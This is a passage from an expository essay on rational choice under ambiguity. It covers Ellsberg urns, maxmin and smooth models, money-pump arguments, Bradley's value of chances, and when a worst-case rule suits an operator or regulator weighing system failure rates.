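The loss function can cause the same problem. A manager might add the term 0.01K² because nobody trusts the estimated rate, rather than because later failures do more harm. The operator can check each adjustment by asking whether it would still be needed if B's rate were known. A shortage of ambulances would still make the hundredth failure worse than the first, but a safety margin on the rate would no longer be needed.

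The same check applies to the smooth model. An operator who dislikes unknown rates in themselves, as well as high totals, should treat B as equivalent to a known rate of 0.0044, as in the last row of the table. But if someone estimated φ from the operator's choices among long deployments, φ may already include the effect of rising losses. Applying it to a loss that also rises would then count that effect twice and exaggerate the operator's caution.

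### Whether a dislike of ambiguity is rational

An operator who understood all this might still prefer known rates as a matter of taste. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that this taste leads to choices that most economists would call irrational. An earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), contains worked examples.

Their examples use a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A winning bet pays $10. A maxmin agent who allows for every mix chooses as most people do. The agent prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, but when yellow is added to both bets, prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

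Now suppose yellow wins automatically, and the agent names red or black only after learning whether the ball is yellow. The agent plans to name red. If the ball is not yellow, the agent updates every distribution in the set. The chance of black is now between one third and one, and the chance of red is between zero and two thirds. Black has the better worst case, so the agent drops the plan.

What follows depends on how the agent deals with this change of mind.

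- An agent who does not foresee it may pay a small fee for the right to choose later, intending to name red. The agent then names black and ends up with the "black or yellow" bet minus the fee, when the same bet was available for free.
- An agent who does foresee it may refuse to learn whether the ball is yellow, even at no cost, so as to name red without being tempted to switch.
- An agent who sticks to the original plan may let past spending affect later choices. Suppose that yellow wins only if the agent pays for it in advance. At a price of $3 the agent pays, and then names red if the ball is not yellow. At $4 the agent doesn't pay, and names black. The information and the remaining bets are the same in both cases, apart from money already spent.

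In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Marciano Siniscalchi defends the second agent. He argues that it is avoiding a loss of control, not information as such. If the agent could commit in advance to any plan, learning more could never hurt, because it could commit to ignoring what it learned. Without that ability, it has to weigh the value of the information against the risk that it will later make a choice it now considers bad.

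The title of Siniscalchi's paper refers to three things that a theory cannot fully do at once: allow every attitude to ambiguity, make later choices depend only on what can still happen, and ensure that the agent will carry out its plans. He thinks which one to give up is a matter of the theorist's taste.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated a comparison with smokers who throw away their cigarettes. They argue that a smoker cannot reason away a craving, but an agent can change how it thinks about uncertainty if that thinking leads to trouble. Siniscalchi sees no useful difference between the two cases if the agent has already considered its preferences and decided to keep them. His defence makes the second agent coherent, but it is of little help to an operator, who runs a pilot in order to act on the results.

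In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), Klaus Nehring accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that treating ambiguity aversion as a taste does not explain why it would be a rational response to poor information. He starts instead from an agent who finds many probability distributions reasonable and cannot honestly choose among them. The agent prefers one option to another only if every reasonable distribution favours it, and otherwise suspends judgment.

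The agent must still choose, and Nehring says the choice should be robust, meaning it should not depend on an arbitrary preference for one distribution. His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods. If some god exists, following the right faith has a utility of 9, following a wrong one −11, and living a secular life −10. If there is no god, any faith has a utility of −1 and a secular life 0.

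The evidence favours none of the faiths, so any choice among them is arbitrary, even though each may look attractive on its own because following it risks little and could gain a lot. Picking one of m faiths at random has an expected utility of −11 + 20/m if one of the gods exists. With more than 20 faiths, a secular life is better than a random pick whether or not one of the gods exists. Nehring concludes that the secular life is the robust choice.

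Nehring shows that under robust choice, how an agent chooses between two options can depend on what else is available, which violates a standard consistency requirement. He also shows that if the agent keeps consistency and gives up a different condition, the result is a version of maxmin. He therefore calls ambiguity aversion a "semi-rational" response.

### A money pump for ambiguity-averse agents

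A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to give up for nothing what they could have kept. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's first agent can be exploited this way, but that agent does not look ahead. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the argument to agents who do.

Suppose Clara can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls is red. She prefers the heads ticket to the red one, and would also prefer a tails ticket to a black one. Someone then offers to tell her whether the coin and the ball match, meaning heads with red or tails with black.

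If they match, the heads and red tickets win or lose together, so she should value them equally. The same is true of tails and black. If they don't match, the red ticket wins exactly when tails does, and the black ticket wins exactly when heads does. Her choice would then depend on which side of the coin she would favour after hearing that they don't match.

- If she would like tails at least as much as heads, she would also like red at least as much as heads. Whatever she hears, she will no longer prefer the heads ticket to the red one.
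- If she would prefer heads to tails, she would also prefer black to tails. Whatever she hears, she will no longer prefer the tails ticket to the black one.

In the first case, suppose Clara would pay more than $2 to have the heads ticket instead of the red one. She holds a heads ticket with a $1 fee attached. She can pay another $1 to end the game, or hear whether the coin and ball match and then decide whether to swap her ticket for a red one with no fee. She foresees that she would swap no matter what she heard. She would rather have the heads ticket with $2 in fees than the red ticket, so she pays the extra $1. She could have kept the same ticket for $1 by turning down every offer.

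The argument assumes that Clara can rank all the options consistently and that she ignores possibilities she has ruled out. It applies to maxmin, Choquet and smooth agents who meet these conditions. It does not apply to Nehring's agent, who leaves some options unranked, though Gustafsson argues elsewhere that such agents are open to money pumps too. It also does not apply to people who prefer known odds only to break a tie.

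Someone who could resolve in advance never to swap would escape the pump, although Elga and Gustafsson cite criticisms of that strategy. They also acknowledge many objections to inferring that someone is irrational because they can be exploited. But the argument makes it harder to defend an operator who would pay to avoid an unknown failure rate on a single run.

This money pump does not work on an expected-utility operator who prefers A to B over 10,000 runs, because the operator would place the same value on a ticket that pays out if a single run fails, whichever system is used.

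### Bradley's account of the value of chances

In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Richard Bradley (2014) defends ambiguity aversion for a single run without giving up Savage's theory. He suggests that a chance of something good can have diminishing value, as money does. Going from no chance of a prize to a one in three chance may be worth more than going from one in three to two in three.

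He applies this to a simpler version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and either 60 black or 60 yellow ones, with equal probability. A bet on red has a one in three chance of winning under either mix, while a bet on black has a chance of either two thirds or zero. Someone for whom chances have diminishing value therefore prefers to bet on red. If both bets also win on yellow, the same person prefers "black or yellow", which has a two in three chance under either mix.

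Savage's theory allows this if a full description of an outcome includes the chance the person had. Losing after having a fair chance may be better than losing after having none. Bradley rejects von Neumann and Morgenstern's claim that a half chance of a good is worth half as much as the good. He adds that diminishing value could also explain why allocating something indivisible by lottery seems better, since two half chances would together be worth more than one certainty.

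When only one good is at stake, Bradley's formula is a special case of the smooth model in which φ measures the value of a chance instead of a dislike of ambiguity. His description of outcomes may also block the money pump, because Clara would not have to value two tickets that win together equally if they had offered different chances.

For a system failure, Bradley's theory can favour either A or B. If the operator regards a successful run as a good, A offers a 0.999 chance of that good, and B offers a chance of either 1 or 0.99. Diminishing value then favours A, even for one run. But if the operator regards a failure as a loss, and each increase in the chance of a loss matters less than the one before, B is better. With the square root as φ, A has a value of −√0.001, or about −0.032, and B has a value of −0.1 × √0.01, or −0.01.

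Bradley counts this reversal in the theory's favour because some experiments have found that people like ambiguity when they face losses, though he says the evidence is fairly sparse. In the study described earlier, people who priced insurance against unlikely losses were averse to ambiguity. An operator would also need a reason to describe the same run as a possible success rather than a possible failure, or the reverse, before using this theory to choose a system.

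### When a worst-case rule is defensible

Expected utility requires probabilities but provides no rule for choosing them. In the abstract of their 2009 *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable. An operator who cannot justify choosing one prior over the others has some reason to look at the worst case among the defensible ones, as in conservative Bayesian inference.

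Suppose the operator can defend any probability from 5% to 20% that B is bad. With the rising loss, B's expected loss is between about 10 and 40. For every probability in this range, B is better than a system with a known failure rate of 0.004 and worse than one with a known rate of 0.0005. The operator needs a further rule only if the other system's known rate is between about 0.0009 and 0.0031. Choosing by the worst case, a 20% probability that B is bad, is cautious but still lets the operator use the evidence that B is probably good.

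The set of priors needs as much justification as a single prior would. If the operator decided that B could conceivably fail once in 20 runs, and judged it by that rate, B's expected loss would rise from 201 to about 3,000. Under expected utility, giving that rate a one in a million chance would add only about 0.003 to the expected loss.

A worst-case rule can also be useful to a regulator who depends on applicants for information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think caution about unknown odds is rational when the other side may know more about the odds or can influence them. In their view, people learn this caution from everyday bets and purchases, then misapply it to urns that nobody has rigged.

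Suppose that 10% of new systems fail once in 100 runs on average, the rest never fail, and each developer knows which kind it has. A good system will pass 459 tests in a row, and a bad one has about a 1% chance of doing so. If the regulator assumes that an untested system has a 10% chance of being bad, a developer with a bad system does best to skip the tests.

The regulator could instead announce that it will treat every untested system as bad. If the tests cost much less than approval is worth, developers with good systems will then run them. Nearly all the remaining untested systems will be bad, so the regulator's assumption will be nearly correct. A regulator that maximises expected utility could adopt this rule for its effect on applicants, without being averse to ambiguity itself.

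The economist Richard Zeckhauser, whom Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite, similarly advises investors to compare what they know with what the other side knows when probabilities are hard to assess. An operator who buys B from a supplier that has tested it privately should ask why the supplier hasn't published the results. An operator who developed B and has seen every test needs this caution only if the people reporting the results stand to gain from a launch.
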